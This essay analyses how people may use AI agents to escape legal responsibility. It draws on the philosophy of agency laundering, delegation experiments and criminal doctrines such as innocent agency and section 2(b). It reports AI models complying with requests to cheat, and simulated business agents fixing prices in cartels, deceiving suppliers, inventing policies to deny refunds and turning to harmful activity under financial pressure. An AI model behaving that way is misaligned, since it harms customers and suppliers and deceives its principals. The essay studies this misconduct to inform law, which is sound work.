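# Responsibility laundering through AI agents and the law against circumvention

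## What responsibility laundering is, and four cases to test the law on

A person launders responsibility by putting an intermediary between themselves and a forbidden act so that they escape blame or liability. The intermediary can be a subordinate, a shell company, a committee or a piece of software. The practice is much older than computers, and the law has several old responses to it. One is the rule that someone who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is the offender. Artificial intelligence adds a new kind of intermediary that can carry out a long task by itself and that no court can punish.

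An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, with little supervision. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. It picks a destination, searches for rooms, pays for the flights and downloads the boarding passes. In another of the paper's examples, the agents of two competing firms collude on price without either firm knowing.

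The operator is whoever deploys and instructs such an agent, and the developer is whoever builds the model or the agent. The principal is the person or company for whom an agent, human or artificial, acts. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats the usual legal definition of agency as one person's capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. Under that definition only a person can be an agent, so an AI agent does not qualify, however closely its work resembles a sales representative's.

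### Agency laundering

In the philosophy paper *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham describe this manoeuvre as a wrong in which someone obscures her moral responsibility by enlisting a technology or process to act, and so keeps others from demanding an explanation of what went wrong. They compare it with money laundering, where a criminal mixes illicit cash with the takings of a lawful business to make it look legal.

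Their main example is deliberately small. The chair of a university department controls its curriculum and wants to abolish "phlogiston studies", an invented subject named after a discarded theory of fire. She could do it alone, but the people who teach it would be furious. So she gives the decision to a committee and fills it with colleagues who she knows want the subject gone. When the complaints arrive, she answers that the committee decided. Rubel and his co-authors find five conditions in this story and hold that agency laundering requires all of them:

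1. The person is morally responsible for some domain. The chair has a duty to look after the curriculum, the power to change it, and the relevant facts.
2. She ensures that some other process, person or entity has part of the causal responsibility in that domain. The curriculum would not change without the committee's work.
3. She ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what the intermediary does. She may do so only by implication: a committee suggests people who weigh evidence and might surprise the chair.
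4. By these means she obscures how far she herself caused the result.
5. She therefore fails to account adequately for events that she is responsible for. She can explain why she delegated, but her actual reasons were about the outcome.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. In a variant of the story, the chair again wants the subject abolished and knows that any committee will vote to abolish it, because hardly anyone in the department defends it. But she convenes the committee because she believes the department should be governed democratically. The committee is not a sham, and she has to account only for forming it. Both chairs foresee and welcome the same result, but they form their committees for different reasons.

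A dividing line based on motive is awkward for a lawyer, because criminal courts mostly set motive aside and ask what the defendant did, intended and knew. The two chairs look much alike on those questions.

The account also leaves open several questions that a court would have to settle. One is the defendant's mental state. An offence may require intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, and the difference between knowledge and negligence often decides the verdict in a criminal trial. Rubel and his co-authors apply their conditions to Facebook, whose automated advertising system had offered advertisers an audience of self-described antisemites. Its chief operating officer replied that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. They write that Facebook may have known of the problem or may merely have been negligent, but that this does not matter for their analysis because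 the company laundered whatever degree of agency it had.

Agency laundering also does not require anyone to do anything forbidden. The chair broke no university rule, and Rubel and colleagues state that a person can launder her agency while meeting her other duties. Responsibility laundering, as a legal problem, starts from a prohibition. It also raises the question, which the philosophers did not need to ask, of whether a court that recognises the manoeuvre has any rule for holding the person behind it responsible.

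The definition of responsibility laundering also leaves unclear whether the laundering must be deliberate, because "so that" can describe an aim or only an effect. A manager who prefers not to hear how the work gets done falls somewhere between the two. Johnston (2023) argues in *The Algorithm Decides* that people can launder their agency without meaning to, for instance when they explain an opaque algorithm in human terms to someone it has turned down.

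### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

People often discuss the same events under the name "responsibility gap". The phrase comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which bases responsibility on control. Matthias argues that a person can justly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences. Otherwise, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory breaks this arrangement, because nobody can specify in advance how it will behave.

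In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker could not have predicted this. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to assume responsibility for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* notes that whether such gaps exist is still an open question in philosophy.

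In a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in laundering a person who can be blamed hides behind the machine. The two may look identical from outside, and a person who wants to launder responsibility has good reason to claim there is a gap. Rubel and colleagues make this point with another of Matthias's examples, a robot toy that learns a new way of running and injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. The manufacturer would be laundering responsibility if it then pleaded that machine learning is opaque and that it could not have anticipated the injury.

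Matthias is closer to this view than his critics sometimes acknowledge. In a footnote he grants that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one examines what the machine did or the earlier decision to sell it or put it to work.

The moral crumple zone is a different error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, while the technology's reputation is protected. Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers attributed to human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control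 room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish describes cases where the wrong person is blamed, whereas laundering lets the responsible party avoid blame. Both can happen in the same event. For example, a company might appoint a junior employee as "human supervisor" of an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. If the agent breaks the law, the company can blame the employee, who never had a real chance to stop it.

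Most delegation is neither of these things. Businesses depend on it, and giving work to an AI agent is not suspect in itself. Rubel and colleagues offer a court case as a model of how to use software and stay answerable. A Wisconsin judge had consulted a computer-generated risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. The court let judges consider such scores as long as they still accounted for their sentences, but forbade them to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

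### How the law builds liability

Moral blame can have a vague target, but a court needs a specific legal person to hold liable. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, sue and be sued. There must also be conduct, meaning something that person did, or failed to do when the law required it. Many wrongs also require causation, and most crimes require a mental state.

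According to the Law Commission, proving causation usually takes two steps. The claimant or prosecutor must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and then that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. Defendants sometimes argue that an intervening cause, unconnected with what they did, broke the chain of causation.

Mental states form a rough scale. A person acts with intention if they mean to bring about a result, with knowledge if they are aware of the relevant fact, and recklessly if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk, if a reasonable person would have noticed and avoided it. Each offence has its own requirement. Perjury in England, for example, requires that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true. According to *Components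 of Federal Criminal Law* (Berris and Foster, 2024), American federal law has no standard scheme, so courts must work out the mental state for each offence from sources such as context and earlier cases.

The same facts can lead to a criminal case, a civil one or both. In a criminal case the state seeks punishment, which can include prison for a human offender, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the injured party typically seeks compensation and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

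Strict liability, which exists in both criminal and civil law, requires no proof of a mental state. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects of strict criminal offences, on the reasoning that anyone who handles them should expect regulation. A strict rule seems a natural remedy for laundering because a defendant gains nothing by arranging not to know, but the prosecutor must still show that the defendant, or someone for whom the defendant answers, committed the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* (2021) describes proposals in the United States to read a mental state into offences that do not mention one. Supporters of the proposals say that strict offences give people no fair warning, while opponents fear that the change would let corporate wrongdoers escape liability.

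### What changes when the intermediary is software

Suppose a human sales representative makes an illegal sale. The representative is a legal person with a mind of their own, and could have refused. A prosecutor can charge them and question them about who gave the order. The employer may also be liable under rules that hold one person responsible for another's wrong.

An AI agent in that position negotiates and completes the sale, but it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts in the United States to take the same view, and notes that an AI agent cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. The manager may have had a guilty mind but taken no part in the sale. The company made the sale, in a sense, but perhaps nobody in it knew. All the elements of the offence may be present without any one legal person having all of them.

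The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to its investors without human review. The system learns to make false statements because they persuade more people, and no employee knows. English law makes it an offence to induce someone to invest with a statement that one knows is false or is reckless about. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show either that it knew the statements were false, which is difficult if nobody read the letters, or that it was aware of the risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The prosecutor might also fail to show recklessness if the system had been carefully developed and tested and the risk had looked remote. There would then be no criminal liability, although investors had been deceived.

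Defendants can also contest causation by arguing that the agent's unpredicted act was an intervening cause or that no one could have foreseen it. The Law Commission finds this argument weaker in the civil law of negligence, where even a very small risk can count as reasonably foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. For example, it might be foreseeable that a household robot moving around an infant could hurt the infant, whatever the reason turns out to be. But a manufacturer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not have breached its duty and would owe nothing.

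Contract law can fail in a similar way. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, writes that a software agent lacks the legal capacity to act under German law. If the agent causes a breach and its operator can show that they violated no obligation themselves, the other party bears the loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the owner then keeps the benefits of the agent's work while third parties carry the risk.

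One proposed remedy is to make the AI itself legally responsible, and critics reply that people would then hide behind it. Waltermann thinks this does not follow, because the law can already hold several parties liable for the same harm. She is right that lawmakers could write a rule that does this for AI agents. Until they do, whether the human is liable for what the agent does depends on doctrines that judges and legislatures made for other intermediaries.

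How well those doctrines cope is disputed, but they may handle accidents fairly well. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the statement concluded that English private law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new liability regime. But it covers only non-deliberate harms and only private law, so it doesn't cover someone who uses an agent to get round a prohibition.

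### The four test cases

We can compare the doctrines using four versions of one story. An exporter is not allowed to sell to a buyer on a government list. Its AI sales agent finds customers, negotiates prices and arranges delivery. The agent sells goods to a reseller, which passes them on to the listed buyer. The versions differ only in what the exporter's manager did beforehand.

1. *Ordered.* The manager told the agent to sell to the listed buyer through the reseller.
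2. *Goal-only.* The manager demanded a revenue target that the exporter could hardly meet lawfully, and asked for no details of how the agent would meet it.
3. *Unmonitored.* After a warning that goods might be reaching the listed buyer, the manager switched off the agent's buyer screening and its logs.
4. *Unforeseen.* The manager's instructions were lawful and the buyer screening was on. The agent went round it.

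In all four cases, the manager's defence is that the agent made the sale. In the ordered case, the manager's intention is plain, but the conduct is in question because the manager only typed an instruction. In the goal-only case, the manager gave no unlawful order and may not have known of any particular sale. Experiments on delegation to machines have examined this kind of instruction. In the unmonitored case, the manager had a specific reason for suspicion and then removed the means of confirming it. The unforeseen case may involve no laundering, and the break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 without any human order raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

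An investigator who arrives afterwards will not know whether the manager failed to monitor the agent or monitored it but did not foresee what it would do. Either manager will say they had no idea, but only the one who monitored the agent can produce the logs.

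## Do people use AI agents to distance themselves from wrongdoing?

The manager in the goal-only case demands a result and does not ask how the agent will reach it. Economists studied this arrangement with human intermediaries before AI agents existed. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had people divide money with a stranger. Those who left the division to an agent of their choice gave the stranger less than those who did it themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let the losers of an unfair division punish the people behind it, and found that someone who had delegated the choice escaped much of the punishment. Experiments with machines have also found that people behave worse when they delegate, but the results are mixed on whether others treat them more leniently for it.

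### Cheating through a machine

The main evidence comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, published in Nature in 2025 as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title. Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

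In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Condition | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported the ten rolls personally | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated, for each face of the die, which number the machine should report | about 75% |
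| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and the honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first. About half of the participants delegated whatever the method of instruction, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method was vague. The study showed no sign that people chose to delegate in order to distance themselves from dishonesty, though many were dishonest once they had delegated.

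Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes explicit rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a rolled one as a six. A dial lets people ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

The order of the results fits this account, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The researchers later asked participants about guilt, responsibility and similar feelings, and found no clear pattern in the answers. They also had not expected honesty to fall as far as it did when participants wrote explicit rules. Plausible deniability cannot explain that drop, because a person who has written "report a six" cannot plausibly deny asking for it. Perhaps some people find it easier to lie when something else files the report.

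The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one step from that setting was classed as a partial cheater. The researchers repeated the analysis using the size of the reported numbers, and the main findings held. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that between a third and a half of the participants with a dial cheated to the fullest extent.

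People now usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so the third study had 390 people write free-text instructions, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By the writers' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate under explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Independent readers found a request for cheating in 40% of the same texts. A language model's classification put the rate at 26%, close to the writers' own, so the readers' higher rate may not mean that the writers judged themselves too leniently.

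People who wrote instructions asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of humans. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. People meant their machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they meant their human agents to declare. So using a machine as the intermediary added little by itself. The large effect in these experiments came from the dial, which is more like a manager's revenue target than written instructions are.

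### Agents that comply

To see how often people refuse a dishonest order, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 more participants to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for complying. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In the tax task, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4.

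The tax results complicate the contrast between human and machine agents. When given a fully dishonest request, both declared the whole income in 35% of cases. But 39% of the humans hid only part of the income, which the machine rarely did, so human conscience often reduced the fraud without preventing it.

The researchers then gave the fully dishonest die-roll requests to four models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Llama complied in 79% of cases and the other three in 98%. To reduce compliance, the researchers added one of three warnings. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the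 user's request.

The warnings reduced cheating overall, mostly because GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to all of them. The other three models still cheated in most cases under every warning except a flat prohibition at the end of the user's request. That prohibition also worked best in the tax task, where the models were more cautious to begin with. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging because nobody can write a separate prohibition for every possible misdeed, but an operator who already knows which act the law forbids needs to write only one.

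People can also delegate wrongdoing without giving any improper instruction, by choosing an agent likely to do it, as the department chair did when she chose her committee. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### How observers respond

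Laundering responsibility also requires other people to blame the wrongdoer less. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

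Judges spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 if the decision-maker had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35). In an exploratory question, judges divided responsibility between decision-maker and adviser on a 100-point scale, and they assigned only about two points more to a decision-maker who had followed an AI than to one who had followed a person.

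Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a larger shift in the same direction. Their four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, described a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the other member was an AI. The standardised effects, which divide the difference by the spread of the answers, ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, or from small to fairly large. They appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little autonomy and so assume that the human had the real discretion. They did not preregister the studies, and the participants only imagined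 the events.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), an earlier laboratory experiment, compared people who delegated to a machine with people who delegated to another person. It concluded, by contrast, that artificial agents may help people evade punishment.

These results may conflict partly because the machine played different roles. A person who takes advice still makes the final choice, and a member of a team shares the work. Someone who delegates, like the exporter's manager, leaves the act to the machine. If so, the least reassuring result is also the most relevant. Neither Leib and colleagues nor Nyilasy and colleagues asked observers to judge someone who had set a vague goal and let a machine pursue it.

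The extra blame in the bank studies fell on the machine's teammate, who had done nothing visibly wrong, as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. It would also be a mistake, then, to treat that blame as proof that laundering fails.

### Agents given only a profit goal

In the die-roll studies, the researchers wrote the programs to turn a dial setting into false reports. A present-day agent told to make a profit has to work out how to do it. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a test of 20 commercial models by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs. Each model ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and instructions to maximise profit that neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

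The agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and told customers that defects were normal product variation. When several of them shared a market and could email each other, some fixed prices. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price. When the researchers charged the agents for the text they generated while reasoning, some responded by dismissing most refund requests, often without reviewing them.

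Soltes regards the agents' misconduct as deliberate, and notes that their reasoning logs can resemble evidence of a guilty mind. The person who typed the instruction to maximise profit may have had no such thoughts. Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the supervising manager responsible, but adds that an autonomous agent loses much of its efficiency if a human has to check every decision.

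Newer models have not improved steadily. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors but performed worse in the simulation. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, set a record in the vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

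By September, the cartels had disappeared from the latest round of tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and earned the most, averaging $14,428. The benchmark used, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, ranks models by their final bank balance, so an operator can pick an agent from the ranking without learning how it earned its money.

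Losses may make matters worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) had agents run small businesses in a simulated economy, where many went bankrupt. They report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent uses, and that the ways out of it were often harmful, including activity on the dark web. A revenue target that a firm can hardly meet lawfully may put an agent under similar pressure.

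A firm's instructions to its AI agent may reveal little about how the agent behaves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, had language models compete in a simulated market where the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. When told only to maximise profit, the models charged $1.67 on average and captured 44% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90 on average but captured only 19% of that profit. They may have been overpricing clumsily rather than coordinating well, but customers paid more either way. An investigator who read the prompt would see that the firm had told its agent not to collude.

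### Laboratory stakes and real firms

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by lying. Nobody risked prosecution or dismissal, and no colleague or auditor was watching. The first study assigned methods of instruction at random, so it does show that the method changed how people behaved, but its percentages do not carry over to companies. Larger sums might tempt more people, and the threat of prison might deter people. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which matters more to an exporter than to an anonymous volunteer.

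Simulated businesses have a similar limit, since no real customer loses a refund. Andon Labs has begun to use real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents compete for profit by devising and running businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 businesses in the first round lost money. But the agents also had to follow rules, including a ban on cold outreach and a requirement to make refunds easy, so the trial does not show what they would have done with a profit goal alone.

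The die-roll task would differ from business even if the payments were larger, because the dice had already landed when participants set the dial and the only way to raise the profit was to lie. A firm can usually raise its revenue honestly, so an outsider who finds a revenue target in an agent's instructions learns much less about the manager's intentions than the researchers learned about participants' intentions from the dial.

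## Causing a crime through an innocent agent

Even if a prosecutor can prove that the exporter's manager wanted the forbidden sale, the manager can reply that the AI agent made it. Since the sixteenth century, criminal courts have rejected that reply when the intermediary was a person who did not know what they were doing. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime without the required mental state, so that whoever set it in motion counts as the offender.

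In *United States v. Ruffin* (1979), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, traced the rule to Saunders, an English case of 1575. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and that she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, although his wife had handed over the apple.

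*Innocent agency*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's official guide to Australia's federal criminal code, includes a stranger case, Michael, from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of poison, called it medicine and asked her to administer it. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had not chosen the boy or planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. A manager who orders a forbidden sale would therefore gain little by arguing that the AI agent reached the buyer in a way the manager had not planned.

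Modern American cases often involve drugs. In United States v. McGee, reproduced on FindLaw, a woman unknowingly carried the illegal drug PCP. McGee challenged his conviction for causing her to possess it, arguing that she had never intended to distribute anything. The court rejected his argument.

### The wording of section 2(b)

The prosecutors in McGee relied on section 2(b) of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The section, in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), is a single sentence, and each part of it matters for software.

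- "Whoever" identifies who can be guilty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite the general definition in federal law, which includes companies and partnerships as well as individuals. The manager and the exporter both qualify, and the AI agent does not.
- "Willfully" is a word that Congress added in 1951. Under McGee, the prosecutor must prove the mental state that the underlying offence requires and also that the defendant willfully caused the act.
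- "Causes an act to be done" is the crucial phrase for AI agents, because it leaves open who or what does the act.
- "Which if directly performed by him or another would be an offense" sets up a comparison. The court imagines the defendant, or someone else, performing the act in person, and considers whether that would have been a crime.
- "Is punishable as a principal" gives the causer the same liability as someone who did the deed personally. "Principal" here means a main offender, not the person for whom an agent acts.

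The words "or another" also date from 1951, and the Ruffin case illustrates their purpose. William Ruffin owned a condemned building in Brooklyn and leased it to a federally funded programme for young mothers, which could not use the building. He collected $115,000 in rent over about four years and passed about $30,000 to the programme's director, Olga Defreitas. The fraud offence applied only to people connected with a funded agency, and Ruffin was not one of them. The jury acquitted Defreitas and convicted Ruffin. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the act would have been an offence if Defreitas, the "another" in this case, had done it with the required intent.

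Prosecutors can use the same words against a manager who argues that the export ban binds only the company. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Alan Heyman, Defendant-appellant* (1986), an account executive at the brokerage Merrill Lynch had no duty to file reports of cash transactions, since the firm's cashiers did that. The court held that section 2(b) could still apply to him.

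All these intermediaries were human, so applying section 2(b) to an AI agent would be a new step, though a small one. The official note to the 1948 text refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality". "Instrumentality" fits a machine well, but lawyers also use the word for unwitting people, so the note is weak evidence of what Congress had in mind. The better argument is that the comparison requires no finding about the intermediary. The sale to the listed buyer would have been an offence if the manager had made it personally, and the manager caused it.

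### Doctrines that need a second person

Other rules on shared crime are harder to apply to AI agents. Section 2(a) covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence. A manager who orders an AI agent to break the law has commanded it in the ordinary sense. But the Second Circuit explained in Ruffin that nobody can be guilty of aiding a crime unless someone committed it. The prosecutor must prove that person's crime, but need not have convicted them. Once the jury had acquitted Defreitas, Ruffin could not be guilty of aiding her. Prosecutors face the same problem whenever the other party is an AI agent, because an AI agent cannot commit an offence.

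There is also a gap when an AI encourages someone to commit a crime. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, told a chatbot that he was an assassin and received approving replies. Krook thinks that a human who had sent those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The gap did not protect Chail, who could still be prosecuted.

Prosecutors can still charge the people around the agent with aiding, such as a colleague who helps the manager write the order. Aiding is much harder to prove against a developer. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, an aider must take some active step with the purpose of making the crime succeed. The guide cites the prosecution of the delivery company FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove intent,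 and they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had served the pharmacies as it served its other customers, and the developer of a general-purpose agent could make the same argument about its users.

Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. A manager and an AI agent count as only one, however detailed the plan they exchange. This matters most before the crime happens, because conspirators are guilty even if they never carry it out. Krook cites two English defendants who were guilty because they had agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, so that he would get a lighter sentence. An investigator who finds the manager's order to the agent before the sale cannot charge conspiracy and would have to prove an attempt, which requires a more advanced step towards the crime. Two managers who agree to use the agent are conspirators. A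 manager and a human reseller who knows where the goods are going may be conspirators too, even if all their communication went through the agent.

Section 20(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act forbids a person to do "through or by means of any other person" what the Act forbids them to do themselves. An AI agent is not a person, so the section's plain words do not cover someone who acts through one. Courts have read the section narrowly even for human intermediaries. Roth reports in *The Role of Section 20(b) in Securities Litigation* that three federal appeals courts require the defendant to have knowingly used someone under their control, although Congress had removed a control requirement from the original bill.

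The loss may be small in practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, revived section 20(b) in 2014 because the Supreme Court had held that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a false statement "makes" it. Under that ruling, a fraudster who fed lies to an innocent speaker could escape the main anti-fraud rule. But if a company's own AI agent writes to investors, no person other than the company has authority over the letters. The company would probably "make" any false statements in them, and the SEC would not need section 20(b).

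### Perpetration through another, or with a tool

Continental lawyers have a broader version of innocent agency, called perpetration through another person, which grew out of the German doctrine of the "man behind" the crime. It covers someone who controls a guilty subordinate or a hierarchy, as well as someone who uses an unwitting person. The statute of the International Criminal Court includes it "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

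Some scholars would put an autonomous weapon in that other person's place. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, disagrees, because an AI system is an instrument, not a person being used like one. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and shelters. Coco would hold the specialist liable as the direct perpetrator, much as if they had pulled a trigger. He adds that the label matters little, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

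This view is useful wherever a statute requires a second person. Australia's federal code punishes someone who procures the "conduct of another person", which seems to exclude software. A prosecutor there could skip innocent agency and charge the manager with making the sale by means of a tool. An American appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, in a civil case under the hacking statute. According to internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's commentary, the court treated the user of an AI shopping agent as the one who had accessed Amazon's website.

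To avoid liability by either route, a defendant must argue that the agent is too independent to be a tool but also cannot be an innocent agent. Mukherjee and Chang come close to that view, arguing that AI systems now fall between the law's only two categories, the controlled tool and the responsible person. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches a swarm of other agents that copy protected material on a vast scale. They believe the user's general request is too remote from the copying to make the user liable.

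They may be right about that user, who asked for nothing unlawful. But the user escapes liability because of what the user wanted and knew, and the agent's independence matters only as evidence of that. In Michael, the mother did not control the boy when he picked up the bottle.

*Innocent Agency* (Aldridge, 1990) objects to the doctrine itself, arguing that convicting people as "constructive" perpetrators creates problems for the principle of legality, which holds that the law must define a crime before anyone is punished for it. If an offence consists of administering poison, someone who never administered any does not obviously fit the definition. Section 2(b) eases this problem because Congress expressly extended liability to people who cause the act. A court that stretched "another person" to include software would bring the problem back.

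### Agents that hire people

Krook believes that AI agents will leave nobody to punish for many crimes. He worries about an agent that plans a crime and hires people through online labour platforms to carry out the physical parts. To prepare a bank robbery, it might pay one worker to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach lock-picking. None of them would need to know about the robbery. The platform RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, though the tasks so far have been milder. One job in February 2026 was to meet a man called David outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

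Krook works through five scenarios, mainly under English law, and judges whether each of four actors would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns to crime after a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
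| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He counts one combination out of 20 with clear liability, ten where liability depends on a mental state such as knowledge or intent, and nine with no liability. The entries are one yes, eight conditional, eight no, two "unlikely" and one "very unlikely". His totals are correct only if the "unlikely" entries count as conditional and the "very unlikely" one counts as no liability.

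The totals also overstate the gap. Five of the negative entries are for the AI agent itself, which no court could convict. A crime can also be punished even if some of the people involved are innocent. When a user orders a robbery, the user is guilty, and a worker who rented the van without knowing what it was for should go free.

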